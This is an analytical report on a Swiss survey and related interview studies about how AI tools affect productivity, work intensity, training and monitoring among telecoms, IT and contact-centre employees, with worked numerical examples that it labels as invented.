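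The gap between the share of employees who complete tasks faster and the share who feel more productive is smallest in IT, at 74% and 64%, and largest in contact centres, at 68% and 47%. This may be because contact-centre staff have less control over how much they get done. An agent who no longer has to type call summaries may still take the same number of calls, because customers decide when to ring.

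The statement about productivity is also the only one on which the industries clearly differ. The kind of work people do probably explains much of the difference. Software development is one of the activities where people most often reported saving time, and 41% of IT respondents do it, compared with 19% in telecoms and 2% in contact centres. The other differences are small. For instance, 29% of contact centre respondents said they more often lack time for breaks, compared with 22% in telecoms, but in a group of 60 contact centre respondents that gap is about four people.

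Among respondents, 77% use AI out of personal interest, and almost as many assume that others expect them to use it. Only about 43% feel pressed to deliver faster results with it. So at least about a third assume they are expected to use AI but don't feel pressed to deliver faster.

While 46% of employees said their work had become more intense, only about 33% said they were more often overwhelmed or stressed, so at least 13% reported more intense work without reporting more stress. However, the statement about stress names "technological changes" as the cause. Someone who copes well with new tools but has too much to do might disagree with it, so it probably misses some of the stress caused by a faster pace.

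Among respondents, 49% feel more confident with AI's support, and 44% are more often unsure whether results contain errors. One person can feel both. For example, a support technician may be more willing to tackle an unfamiliar fault because AI explains it to her, but less certain that the explanation is right. The statement about errors covers both the respondent's own results and the AI's, so it is impossible to separate distrust of the tool from self-doubt. More doubt is not necessarily bad, because AI tools do make mistakes and an employee who has noticed this is better placed to catch them.

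### Frequent users, rare users and non-users

Ecoplan also compared people by how often they use AI. The table leaves out those who use it once a week, who make up 7% of the sample.

| Agreed that, since AI became more important, they … | Daily or several times a week (about 390 people) | Less than once a week (about 36) | Never (about 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| are more productive | 58% | 14% | 0% |
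| feel more confident | 55% | 19% | 0% |
| enjoy work more | 44% | 17% | 4% |
| are more often unsure about errors | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| more often do several tasks at once | 52% | 26% | 19% |
| have more intense work | 49% | 26% | 28% |
| feel more time pressure | 38% | 20% | 31% |
| feel pressed to deliver faster with AI | 42% | 25% | 54% |
| find work and free time blurring more | 27% | 15% | 16% |
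| are more often unsure about internal rules | 37% | 31% | 27% |
| more often lack time for breaks | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| are more often overwhelmed or stressed | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| think more often about their future | 69% | 67% | 58% |

Frequent users agreed more often than rare users with every statement. The gap was 44 points for productivity, 23 for intensity and only two for feeling overwhelmed or stressed. Taken at face value, people who use AI a lot gain more productivity from it and work at a faster pace, but are about as likely as rare users to feel that technological change is too much for them.

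The small size of the groups limits what these results can show. The 14% of rare users who felt more productive are about five people. If five more had agreed, the figure would be 28%, still only half that of the frequent users, so the productivity gap in this sample does not depend on a few answers. The gap in intensity is narrower, but still wider than chance alone would usually produce between random groups of these sizes.

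The result for feeling overwhelmed is much less certain. Even if the 26 non-users were a random sample, the true share of non-users who feel overwhelmed could be anywhere from 13% to 49%. Two of the three groups are so small that their similar percentages do not establish that overload is unrelated to AI use.

Of the 26 respondents who never use AI, 14 (54%) feel pressed to deliver results faster with its help, a surprisingly high share. This is weak evidence that the pressure falls hardest on non-users, because if three of them had answered differently, the share would be 42%, the same as among frequent users. The gap between non-users and rare users is harder to attribute to chance, since only nine of the 36 rare users agreed. But thirteen statements and three groups give 39 such comparisons, and a few large gaps are likely to turn up by luck.

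The 14 answers show that some people feel this pressure without using AI. A manager may be urging them to start, or they may be trying to match colleagues who already use it. The statement does not distinguish pressure to use AI from pressure caused by using it, which is a different problem.

Even a reliable difference between groups doesn't show what caused it. Ecoplan notes that frequent use may lead to better experiences with AI, or that people may use it often because they already find it helpful. Similarly, using AI heavily may make work more intense, but people with too much to do have the most reason to try a tool meant to save time. A person's job may also affect both AI use and work intensity. Developers, for example, use AI more than most, and some may face tighter deadlines for reasons unrelated to AI.

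The wording of the statements may also partly explain why frequent users agreed more often with all thirteen. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a month may feel that AI has not become important in her working day, so she has little reason to agree with any sentence beginning "Since AI became more important in my working day", whether it describes a benefit or a burden. This would make frequent users look both more productive and more hurried, even if AI had changed nobody's pace.

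### How many people reported both

The two headline results are that 52% of respondents reported being more productive and 46% reported more intense work. Ecoplan says the published analysis cannot show whether the same people reported both, because it counts the answers to each statement separately. That overlap would be needed to conclude that AI makes people faster and then fills the time it frees with more work.

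The totals limit how many respondents could have reported both, as they did for developers who saved time and developers who found their work more demanding. The two shares, 52% and 46%, add up to less than 100%, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 46% of respondents.

The breakdown by frequency of use slightly narrows the possible range for the share of respondents who reported both higher productivity and more intense work. Among frequent users, 58% felt more productive and 49% had more intense work. These shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of this group, or about 27 people, reported both. This raises the minimum from zero to about 5% of all respondents. Among rare users and non-users, about 16 people reported more intense work but only about five felt more productive, so at least 11 had more intense work without higher productivity. This lowers the maximum from 46% to about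 44%.

The range from 5% to 44% is still wide enough to cover very different workplaces. The table shows both ends of the range and the overlap expected if the two experiences were unrelated, which is 0.52 × 0.46, or about 24%.

| Out of 100 respondents | Smallest overlap | Unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive and more intense | 5 | 24 | 44 |
| More productive only | 47 | 28 | 8 |
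| More intense only | 41 | 22 | 2 |
| Neither | 7 | 26 | 46 |

With the smallest overlap, most people who became more productive would not face a faster pace, but colleagues who gained little would. A company would then do best to find out why AI works badly for those colleagues. With the largest overlap, 44 of the 52 more productive people would also have more intense work, while nearly half of all respondents would have noticed neither change. The company would then have to look at what happens to the time its most productive employees save. All three columns fit the published totals equally well.

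A cross-tabulation of the two statements would show which column is closest by counting the respondents in each of the four rows. Ecoplan could produce it from the existing questionnaires, since each contains one person's answers to both statements. The table would be most useful if it covered only frequent users. They agreed more often with both statements, so mixing them with rare users and non-users creates some overlap even if productivity and intensity are unrelated among people who use AI equally often. There are about 390 frequent users, enough to fill four cells, while the 60 contact-centre respondents would average only about 15 per cell.

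Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which would inflate the number who reported both changes. Ecoplan could check whether those people also agreed with nearly every other statement.

Some outside evidence suggests that the two experiences can go together. ZHAW's *KI bei der Arbeit* (2026), a press release on a qualitative study, describes professionals and managers who use generative AI every day, view it mostly positively and also feel rising pressure from expectations. This makes an overlap near the minimum less plausible, but it doesn't show what the actual percentage is.

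### Thinking about the future

Overall, 68% of respondents agreed that they think about their professional future more often, the highest share for any statement. The share was at least 64% in each of the three main industries and 58% among non-users (15 of 26 people). This does not seem to depend much on using the tools.

Ecoplan is right to be cautious about this figure, because the statement does not mention worry. A developer who wonders whether her job will exist in five years would agree with it, and so would one who is thinking of moving into a better-paid AI role. Some of those who agreed also benefit from AI. The two shares, 52% and 68%, add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents both feel more productive and think more often about their future.

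About 58% of respondents are preparing for new or changed roles connected with AI, plan to, or are at least interested in doing so, which suggests that curiosity or ambition accounts for part of the 68%. But 47% of the 87 managers said that dealing with fears in their team was a challenge for them, and a few respondents raised job security in their own words.

The Swiss HR-Barometer asked about fear directly and, according to Netzwoche, found that only 11% of respondents were afraid of losing their job because of new technologies or AI, though 23% thought it likely that some of their tasks would be automated and 36% expected automation to increase unemployment. Employees in telecoms and IT may well be more afraid than average, since AI could do more of their work, but fear would have to be about six times as common among Syndicom's respondents to explain the whole 68%.

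It is therefore safest to read the figure as a measure of how much people think about their future. Netzwoche's *KI belastet Arbeitnehmende in der ICT-Branche* (2026) mentions fear of job loss in its opening lines, but also notes that the thoughts may be positive or negative. The survey could have resolved this by asking whether people felt more hopeful or more worried about their future.

### More work or faster work

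None of the thirteen statements is about whether AI has made the working day easier. Respondents who found their work easier could say that they enjoyed it more or had become more productive, but neither means the same thing. The survey therefore has no figure comparable to the 30% in the HR-Barometer who felt that AI and automation eased their work.

The survey has no baseline from before AI and no published question about hours, so it offers only indirect signs of longer days. About 25% of respondents said they more often lack time for breaks, and a similar share said work and free time blur more. Someone who skips a break works longer, but the answers don't show how often this happens or how many minutes it adds.

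Forty-nine percent of respondents said they more often do several tasks at once. This doesn't necessarily mean they have more work, because they may be switching more often between the same number of tasks. For example, a developer may start on a second problem while an AI tool works on the first, and still finish the same number of problems in a week.

The survey's closest measure of the amount of work comes from a different set of statements, where 25% of respondents, about 120 people, agreed that they could hardly manage their workload without AI. The share was 33% in IT, 23% in telecoms and 15% in contact centres. One possible explanation is that employers have given them more work because they expect them to use AI.

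However, people can depend on AI without having more work than before, as two invented employees show. The first is the technician from the beginning, who now writes six fault reports a day instead of four. Without AI, six reports would take her six hours instead of four, and her four hours of other duties would bring her day to ten hours. She agrees that she could hardly manage without AI.

Her colleague has always had to write six reports a day on top of four hours of other duties, so before AI she regularly worked ten hours. With AI she finishes in eight. She agrees that she could hardly manage without it.

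| | Technician | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per day before AI | 4 | 6 |
| Reports per day now | 6 | 6 |
| Hours per day before AI | 8 | 10 |
| Hours per day now | 8 | 8 |
| Could hardly manage without AI | Agrees | Agrees |

AI gave the technician more work and shortened her colleague's days, yet both count towards the 25%. The real respondents probably include people like each of them, in unknown proportions. Others may have taken over the duties of someone who left, or may have got used to the tool and find it hard to imagine working without it. Dependence on technology is a poor measure of the amount of work. Nearly half of the HR-Barometer's respondents said that they rely on digital systems working properly in their daily work, which hardly means that these systems have given them more to do.

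The survey has no figure for whether AI gave people more work or longer hours, so Swissinfo's phrase "a growing workload" has no basis in the published answers if it is meant that way. The survey supports the claim that AI raises workload only if "workload" includes a faster pace, which 46% of respondents noticed, or harder tasks, which they reported in a fifth of their ratings.

Ecoplan could have measured the amount of work by asking how many reports, tickets or calls people handle in a normal week and how many they handled a year earlier. It could have measured hours by asking about overtime. People remember such numbers imperfectly, but their answers would at least have distinguished the technician from her colleague.

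## Training, company rules and planning

### How employees learn to use AI

Learning to use AI takes time too, and most respondents do it largely on their own. The table lists how they learn now and what they would like their company to offer. They could choose several answers to each question.

| How they learn now | Share | What they want from their company | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying things out at work | 87% | Practical workshops and courses | 56% |
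| Exchange with colleagues | 65% | A fixed time budget for self-study and trying out tools | 40% |
| Videos, blogs and other material they chose | 55% | Tasks that explicitly call for AI | 35% |
| Learning materials from the employer | 34% | Learning materials | 34% |
| Internal workshops or training | 30% | Regular exchange with colleagues | 34% |
| External courses | 15% | Individual coaching or mentoring | 24% |
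| Coaching or mentoring | 3% | Extensive external training | 22% |
| Have hardly engaged with AI so far | 7% | None of these | 11% |

Of the respondents, 56% want workshops and 30% learn in internal ones, so at least 26% want workshops but don't currently learn that way inside their company. Similarly, at least 21% want coaching but don't currently get it inside their company. The share who want learning materials equals the share who have them, at 34%, but these may be different people, so the equal figures don't show that companies already meet the demand.

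Daily users asked for many of these offers more often than people who rarely or never use AI. Ecoplan does not know why. Some non-users may not need AI in their jobs, while others may know too little about it to say what would help. If companies train only the people who ask, those with the least practice could fall further behind.

When asked separately what would help them use AI better, 55% of respondents chose practical help with their own work, 34% chose access to suitable tools, and 31% chose a person to turn to. A general introduction to chatbots would probably not meet the need for practical help. The survey did not measure how good the existing training is.

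Employees in other Swiss industries also seem to be developing their skills. In the HR-Barometer, 62% said they were actively doing so, and 70% felt well equipped for the demands of digital technology, according to Netzwoche. However, employees' confidence in their digital skills was slightly lower than in 2020.

### Why learning can add to a full day

Ecoplan did not ask how many hours people spend learning or whether their employer relieves them of other work while they learn. The following argument about workload is therefore not a survey result.

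The technician who writes four fault reports a day will eventually need 40 minutes for each with AI, instead of 60. But suppose she needs 80 at first, because she tries out different instructions and rewrites poor drafts. The extra 20 minutes per report add up to 80 minutes a day, and to more than 13 hours over ten working days. She has to take this time from her other duties, her breaks or her evenings.

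Once she has learned to use the tool, she saves 80 minutes a day and needs another ten working days to recover the time she spent learning. She recovers it only if she still has four reports to write. If her team leader raises the number to six as soon as she gets faster, she never recovers it.

Workshops and trial and error both take time, but managers can plan around a workshop because it is in the calendar, whereas trial and error is not scheduled. Learning from colleagues also takes up the time of the person explaining, and everyone may have to learn again when a new version of the tool comes out. A fixed time budget would make this work visible, but it would help little if the number of reports stayed the same during those hours.

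The literature and interviews that Ecoplan used support part of this argument. They suggest that employees need time, suitable tools and real tasks to practise on, as well as courses. The 40% who want a time budget may lack time to learn, but some may already have that time and want it guaranteed.

Self-directed learning is also common outside the large companies that dominate the Syndicom survey. *Generative KI bei der Arbeit* (Majkovic, Kornfeind and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the ZHAW interviews with daily AI users, covers 30 people, 26 of them from small and medium-sized companies. Most planned to keep up with AI through digital media, practice and colleagues, and just under a third planned formal training. One interviewee spent more than 1,000 francs a year of their own money on AI accounts. Because so much learning is informal, Majkovic and colleagues recommend that companies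 give teams resources and protected room to experiment.

### Skills and job profiles

Two abilities stand out among those that respondents consider more important since the spread of AI: analytical and critical thinking, and the willingness to learn and adapt to new technology. For each, 76% of those who could judge said it had become somewhat or much more important, which would be around 70% of all 492 respondents.

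About half of respondents saw a growing need to solve complex problems (53%), communicate clearly (52%), be creative (51%) and apply knowledge in new situations (51%). About half saw no change in the need for cooperation, empathy and conflict resolution, while a third saw an increase.

It is easy to agree that critical thinking matters more, so the 76% figure alone is weak evidence of what people do differently. In their written comments, respondents give more specific examples, such as checking AI results, judging sources and recognising invented statements, all of which take time. Ecoplan points out that a human sign-off offers little protection if workload or time pressure leaves no room for a careful check. Companies that rely on their employees' judgement therefore have to give them time for these checks.

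Ecoplan also asked what people need to know to work with AI. Data protection and safe use came first, with 84% calling them important, followed by giving AI clear instructions (81%) and understanding how the tools work (80%). The industries differed most on assessing and choosing tools, which 74% in IT considered important but only 42% in contact centres. Contact-centre staff may have less choice of tools, since they use fewer that they picked themselves.

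On the direction of their own job profile, respondents answered as follows:

- 43% need a broader understanding of different tasks as well as in-depth expertise.
- 37% see no clear change so far.
- 10% see their profile becoming broader.
- 9% see it becoming more specialised.

The first and third groups, 53% together, report a broader profile. Ecoplan describes the first group's profiles as also becoming deeper, but that group's answer refers to expertise that people *still* need, so it does not show that they need more of it than before. A broader profile could add to people's work if they have to keep up with more subjects while remaining experts in their own, but Ecoplan did not ask about that.

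Fourteen per cent of respondents are already training for a new or changed role connected with AI, such as "AI product owner" or "AI integration specialist", and 8% plan to do so soon. Another 36% are interested but have taken no steps, and 41% say it is not an issue at present. The survey does not show how many such jobs exist, so it is unclear whether the 36% lack training, time or a vacancy to train for.

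### Company rules

Sixty per cent of respondents said that their company clearly regulates the use of AI, for instance by specifying tools, areas of use or tasks. About a quarter knew of only general rules or guidelines, and 9% said that their company allows AI but has few or no rules for it.

Ecoplan also asked how companies protect sensitive data when employees use external AI tools. Binding written guidelines were the most common answer (74%), followed by training or awareness campaigns (54%) and technical blocks on risky tools (33%). Eight per cent said that only the general data protection rules apply, and 9% did not know.

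Employees of larger companies reported clear rules more often. The high overall figures may therefore partly reflect how many respondents work for very large employers.

Roughly 38% are more often unsure about internal rules, but the published totals do not show how many of them work under clear rules. If few do, clearer rules might help, but if most do, the rules may be too long, change too often or be too hard to apply to a particular case.

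The study does not cover whether employees break company rules when they use tools they chose themselves, so its figures on such tools do not measure misconduct. Several of the specialists Ecoplan interviewed thought that banning external tools was not enough and that employees need safe alternatives that work in practice.

The second is whether AI systems process data about the employees themselves. The 84% who consider data protection important were asked about using AI safely, such as which data they may enter, not about whether software evaluates their calls, working speed or behaviour. Such monitoring matters for work pressure, especially in contact centres, where AI can analyse far more conversations than a supervisor could. Ecoplan's interviews suggest that this analysis can help with quality control but also increase pressure to perform and the feeling of being watched. The survey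 did not measure how many respondents experience this.

### The wish for a say

Employees would like a say in how companies introduce AI. In the survey, 71% considered it very or somewhat important that companies involve the social partners when AI applications directly affect employees, and 74% said the same about opportunities to participate at the workplace, such as feedback rounds and helping to shape AI processes.

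Both figures, especially the first, are probably higher because Syndicom recruited respondents through its own channels. Respondents also did not have to weigh one wish against another. About 93% called clear legal and ethical limits important, and as many wanted balanced information about opportunities and risks. Participation had somewhat less support than either.

The 74% also does not show support for a particular legal right, since someone could want feedback rounds without wanting a right of co-decision. Syndicom (2026) goes further than the survey's wording by demanding "strong" participation rights for employees, their representatives and unions when companies introduce and use AI.

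Involving employees early can have practical benefits, as Ecoplan's interviewees also argued. A service agent, for example, knows which customer requests don't fit the standard procedure and may notice that an AI tool handles them badly before the company introduces it everywhere. If nobody asks her, she may have to correct the same errors every day. A few survey respondents also commented that they wanted to be free to do without AI in certain situations.

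Ecoplan did not examine how participation works in individual companies. The 71% and 74% figures measure how important participation is to respondents, not whether their employers already offer it.

### What managers know about planning

Only the 87 respondents who manage staff answered the questions about company planning. Ecoplan's English summary calls them "executives", which may make them sound more senior than they were. In the German report, the only criterion is managing people, so a team leader would qualify.

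| Does the company have … | Yes | Partly | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an overall strategy for where and how to use AI? | 36% | 38% | 8% | 17% |
| a plan for the skills and job profiles it will need? | 23% | 22% | 10% | 45% |
| transparent steering of changes to structures and work processes? | 10% | 24% | 24% | 41% |

Of the 87 managers, 74% know of a full or partial AI strategy, 45% know of full or partial planning for skills and profiles, and 34% know of at least partly transparent steering. These are shares of managers, not companies. Many of the managers probably work for the same few employers, so some may have given different answers about the same company.

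A manager who answered "don't know" about skills planning may work for a company that has a plan. The personnel department may have a draft it hasn't shared, or the plan may cover only another division, and a team leader in a company with more than 10,000 employees could easily be unaware of either. Managers reported a full or partial plan in 45% of cases, but the share would be 90% if every manager who didn't know worked for a company that had one.

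Most of the gap between strategy and skills planning comes from managers who gave no definite answer. Only 8% said their company had no strategy, and 10% said it had no skills planning. Among managers who gave a definite answer, 90% reported at least a partial strategy and 82% at least partial skills planning. Ecoplan writes in one passage that companies' strategic planning is "further advanced" than their planning for the consequences, but the answers support only its more careful statement that managers see the strategy more often.

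The third question is different because it is about *transparent* steering. For the 41% of managers who answered "don't know", any steering at their company is not very transparent. The company may still have detailed plans for changing its work processes, so their answer is only weak evidence that no plan exists.

Ecoplan asked the 39 managers who knew of at least partial skills planning two further questions. Twelve said the company makes the plan fully transparent to employees, and 23 said it does so partly. Twenty said the plan fully provides for developing employees' skills, and another 14 said it partly does. Thus 34 of the 87 managers (39%) know of a plan that includes at least some staff development.

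Managers have to deal with AI in their teams whether or not they know of a plan for it. The issues that concern them include data protection and confidentiality (62%), raising awareness of opportunities and risks (60%), quality control (55%) and employees' lack of AI knowledge (43%). They tend to use AI themselves more for preparing conversations, writing feedback or communicating with the team than for recruitment or performance reviews.

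Many managers have also noticed new roles in their companies, most often for integrating AI into systems and processes (40%), working with data (39%) and AI training or coaching (38%). Yet only 3% of respondents learn through coaching or mentoring. This difference could arise because many managers in a large company may know of the same coach, who works with only a few employees. About a quarter of managers have seen no new AI roles.

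### Entry-level and senior positions

Ecoplan asked managers which positions in their area had come to require more work experience. Just over half (53%) had noticed no increase. The others could name several levels, and 25% named senior positions, 23% management, 20% entry-level jobs and 18% junior or mid-level jobs. Only about four more managers named senior positions than entry-level jobs.

| Required experience has risen for … | Telecoms (39 managers) | IT (20) | Contact centres (14) |
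|---|---|---|---|
| entry-level positions | 18% | 25% | 21% |
| junior and mid-level positions | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| senior positions | 21% | 45% | 21% |
| management positions | 21% | 25% | 36% |
| no increase noticed | 54% | 40% | 57% |

The 45% for senior positions in IT represents only nine people. If three of them had answered differently, the share would be 30%. The figures for entry-level positions represent seven managers in telecoms, five in IT and three in contact centres, which is too few to rank the industries.

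The question does not mention AI, so managers may have been thinking of other reasons for asking for more experience. It also covers job requirements, not the number of vacancies. A company could hire fewer young people without changing its entry requirements.

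## Interviews and workplace case studies on how saved time becomes more work

Surveys can count the people whose work has become faster, but researchers need to interview or observe employees to find out what happens to the time saved. They can then learn who noticed the saving, what the employee did next and whether anyone asked for more work. These studies can't establish how common the experience is, because they include a few dozen people at most and often select heavy AI users.

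### What the seven specialists described

The specialists Ecoplan interviewed mostly described companies adding AI to existing processes step by step. They credited it with less rework and better information, but also said that the pace of work, the number of parallel tasks and the effort of checking can rise. If AI takes over standard steps, special cases and difficult decisions can make up more of the remaining work.

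Ecoplan does not report which of the seven interviewees made each point or how many agreed. This matters because they had different interests. A personnel specialist at Swisscom or Sunrise has little reason to exaggerate the strain that AI causes, so a remark that the pace of work is rising would be stronger evidence from her than from an outside researcher.

One company representative said the goal was to handle the same volume of business with fewer staff. Ecoplan reports this in a passage on contact centres, so the speaker probably represented one of the two contact-centre firms. Ecoplan does not say whether the company has acted on this goal.

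According to the same passage, automatic summaries can reduce agents' work after a call. A calculation shows how such a time saving could be consistent with the goal of having fewer staff.

### Two minutes saved per call

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten agents at a contact centre take 400 calls a day, or 40 each. Each call takes seven minutes of conversation and three minutes of writing up. Each agent works 480 minutes a day and spends 400 of them on calls and write-ups. The other 80 minutes go on short breaks, waiting for the next call and talking to colleagues.

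The company then introduces an AI tool that drafts the summaries. This cuts the time for each write-up from three minutes to one and saves each agent 80 minutes a day. The table shows what could happen to that time.

| What the company does | Agents | Calls per agent | Minutes talking | Minutes writing up | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 40 | 280 | 120 | 80 |
| Changes nothing else | 10 | 40 | 280 | 40 | 160 |
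| Allows two more minutes of conversation per call | 10 | 40 | 360 | 40 | 80 |
| Takes on 100 more calls a day | 10 | 50 | 350 | 50 | 80 |
| Cuts the team to eight | 8 | 50 | 350 | 50 | 80 |

If the company changes nothing else, the agents wait longer between calls. They use up that time only if the company decides to change staffing, call volume or the length of conversations.

For an agent who stays, the last two rows are identical, whether the company has gained business or cut two jobs. Her timesheet would still show 400 busy minutes, but she handles 25% more calls and spends 70 more minutes talking to customers. Writing up a call may have been dull, but it gave her three minutes without a customer on the line.

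The tool may also save less time than the company expected. Suppose the drafts need so much correction that writing up each call takes two and a half minutes. With ten agents, each would still gain 20 minutes a day. But if the company has already cut the team to eight, each agent's 50 calls take nine and a half minutes apiece, or 475 minutes in total, which leaves five minutes of the shift for everything else.

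### More tasks and higher expectations

Many employees outside contact centres have more freedom to decide what to do next, and they often choose more work. Majkovic and colleagues, who interviewed 30 daily users of generative AI for about an hour each in late 2025, found that most of the saved time went into other tasks or more tasks of the same kind. One interviewee welcomed this: "I'm pleased, because then I can tackle the next piece of work." Some used the time to improve the quality of their work or develop their skills, but few spent it with colleagues.

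Even so, most of the 30 felt that AI relieved them. Some felt both relief and pressure, and only a small group felt mainly pressure. Employees can do more and still feel relieved if AI takes over a tedious task and they replace it with a more interesting one. About half said their work had become more valuable, partly because they had more time for demanding tasks.

Those who felt pressure traced it mainly to rising expectations about speed and output, and to the effort of keeping up with new technology. One interviewee felt relieved first and pressured second. This person saw AI as an unfair advantage over colleagues who did not use it, and expected the advantage to turn into pressure once everyone did. The chain would run like this:

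1. An early user finishes sooner than her colleagues and keeps the time she saves.
2. Her colleagues start using the tool, and the team's output rises.
3. Managers come to regard the higher output as normal.
4. Everyone now needs the tool to meet expectations, and the early user's spare time is gone.

Most interviewees had not reached the third step, and few had discussed the time they saved with their manager. In one case, the managers hardly used AI themselves. Where they had discussed it, the savings often went straight into work planning. "The efficiency gain is already factored in," one person said, adding that the workload was rising with it. So some of the relief may have lasted only because managers had not yet noticed the time savings.

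Paul Meyrat, a senior AI officer in the city of Zurich's IT department, let Majkovic and colleagues print parts of his interview under his name. He said he could no longer manage the quantity or quality of his work without generative AI. A quarter of Syndicom's respondents agreed with a similar statement, but Meyrat's answer is clearer because he also said he does more now. Like the technician who went from four reports to six, he has taken on more work, but he seems to welcome it and considers it more valuable.

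The interviews probably overstate how often AI brings relief. Majkovic and colleagues interviewed only people who used AI every day, which excluded anyone who had found it a burden and given up. Half of the interviewees were managers and 25 had at least a degree from a university of applied sciences, which suggests they had more control over their time than contact-centre agents do. In autumn 2024 the same institute surveyed 426 professionals and managers in Switzerland and found signs that heavier AI use was associated with a faster pace of work and less exchange with colleagues.

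### Wider jobs, shorter pauses and parallel tasks

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how saved time becomes more work at a US technology company with 200 employees and broad access to generative AI. For eight months, Ye regularly visited the company, where she observed people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. According to Fortune (2026), the interviewees came from engineering, product, design, research and operations, and people took on more work even when nobody forced them to use AI.

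Laura Counts, who interviewed Ye for Berkeley's Haas School of Business, quotes the two researchers' finding that employees worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, "often without being asked to do so". Ye described three ways this happened.

AI widens jobs by making unfamiliar tasks look manageable. Employees then try work that someone else would previously have done or that nobody would have attempted. For instance, a designer might begin to write code that she would once have requested from an engineer. AI may help her write it faster than she could alone, but the coding still adds to her work because it wasn't previously part of her job.

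Because employees could start a task with just a short instruction to an AI tool, they sent instructions during lunch, before meetings or in the evening when an idea occurred to them. Each instruction took little time, but together they removed some of the natural stopping points in the day.

While AI works in the background, employees can review code, write a document or sit in a meeting. Some people ran several AI agents at once. Employees who work this way no longer wait for the AI to finish, but they have to keep several unfinished tasks in mind and switch between them.

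Expectations can then make the extra work permanent. Ye described a cycle in which greater capability leads to more output, which raises expectations and pushes people to take on still more. At first the extra effort feels voluntary and even exciting, so employees and managers find it hard to notice when it has become the new standard.

Ye was most surprised by a contrast in how people talked about their work. When they described using the tool from moment to moment, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. But some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. This may be one reason Majkovic and colleagues heard so much about relief, since someone thinking of the last report she finished with AI may answer differently from someone thinking of the last three months. The two studies may also differ because their participants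 had different jobs and employers.

The Berkeley study is good evidence that work can intensify without managers ordering it. Ye and Ranganathan began without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces or increases work. However, their research is still in progress and covers a single company, with no comparison to a similar company that doesn't use AI, so some of the extra work could have come from growth or from a culture that rewards initiative. The results are probably more relevant to Swiss software developers than to network technicians, who can't repair a cable in the background during a meeting.

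Ye recommends that companies deliberately pace work with AI. They could build in short pauses before major decisions, review non-urgent AI results in batches instead of reacting to each one, and protect time for concentration and conversation. This could help people who give themselves extra work, but it would do much less for a contact-centre agent whose next call comes from a queue.

### Checking and correcting

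AI can also replace one kind of effort with another. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at a call centre for electricity customers in China and interviewed 13 employees about a tool that transcribes calls, suggests entries for forms and is meant to recognise customers' emotions.

The transcript helped agents because they could scroll back to find an address instead of having to remember it or ask for it again. When one agent's headset failed so that he could speak but not hear, he continued the call by reading the customer's words on the screen.

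The forms caused more trouble because the tool wrote long descriptions in everyday language, while the company required short entries in its own standard terms. Agents had to cut and reword the text, and one team leader said that typing it from scratch might have been quicker. The tool also split up phone numbers, confused words that sound alike and often failed with strong accents or Cantonese. In calls longer than half an hour, it sometimes transcribed only the first 10 or 15 minutes.

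An agent cannot know in advance which entries are wrong, so she has to check them all. The team leader warned that accepting the suggestions unchecked would lead to many errors. A wrong address, for example, can send a job to the wrong supply unit. The agent saves time only if reading and correcting the entries takes less time than typing them did.

Qin and colleagues leave open whether the tool raised or lowered the psychological burden overall. Agents were generally positive about it, but found unnecessary text frustrating when they were busy. The study covers one centre, and three of its authors work for a power-grid company, which could have made agents more cautious in interviews. Speech recognition has also improved since then, so today's tools may need less correction. Agents would still have to check a better tool's output, unless the company accepted some undetected errors.

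### The difficult calls that remain

Ecoplan's interviewees said that virtual systems already sort or handle some standard enquiries, while advice, unusual technical problems and decisions that require judgement stay with employees. Sean O'Brady of McMaster University in Canada, who studies North American call centres, likewise told Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, that AI can do the simple work, which leaves agents with more complex calls and angrier callers. Many callers have already struggled with a chatbot before they reach a person.

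A second invented example shows why fewer calls can mean harder work. Ten agents again take 400 calls a day, but this time half are simple and take five minutes each, while the other half are difficult and take 15. Each agent takes 20 of each kind, which adds up to 400 minutes. A chatbot then handles 160 of the 200 simple calls.

| | Before the chatbot | With the chatbot, ten agents | With the chatbot, eight agents |
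|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calls per agent | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Difficult calls per agent | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Minutes on calls | 400 | 320 | 400 |

If the company keeps all ten agents, each has as many difficult calls as before and a total of 80 more minutes between calls per shift. If it cuts the team to eight, each agent takes 30 calls instead of 40, but 25 of them are difficult. A manager who only counts calls would conclude that each agent is doing less work. If the company also kept its old target of 40 calls, an agent would need almost nine hours to meet it with this mix of calls, but a shift lasts eight hours.

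The simple calls may also have given her a rest. Resetting a password takes little thought and usually leaves the customer satisfied, which can help after an unpleasant conversation. Some agents will still prefer the new mix of calls, because difficult problems can be more interesting than repeated password resets.

O'Brady said that many call-centre workers take medication and that more of them now need stress leave. He gave no figures in the interview and mentioned other causes of strain, such as cost-cutting, outsourcing and close monitoring, so it is unclear how much of the stress comes from harder calls. In the Syndicom survey, only a minority of those who rated customer contact found it more demanding, so either the shift towards difficult cases had not reached most of them or they had not experienced it as harder work.

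### When software analyses every call

AI analysis of calls can help with quality control, but Ecoplan's interviewees warned that it can also put agents under pressure. It can cover additional features of a conversation. The pressure arises even if the number of calls stays the same. An agent who knows that any sentence may count against her has to concentrate on how she sounds as well as on the customer's problem.

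O'Brady said AI-generated transcripts can affect job security. When a manager criticised an agent for a bad call, the union could once reply that she had had a bad week but a good year. Now the manager can search the transcripts for every mistake she has made. Even the best agents make mistakes, so an employer can collect such evidence against anyone it wants to dismiss, including someone who has complained about working conditions.

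Much of the effect on workers depends on how the company uses AI feedback on calls. *AI and Job Quality*, a report by the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares workplaces that used this feedback only for coaching with others that included it in performance evaluations. Workers who received it as coaching could put it in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense. Evaluations often lacked that context, which made the results somewhat arbitrary. The report also cites a 2020 study by O'Brady and Virginia Doellgast, a researcher on employment relations, as evidence that punitive monitoring in call centres increases stress.

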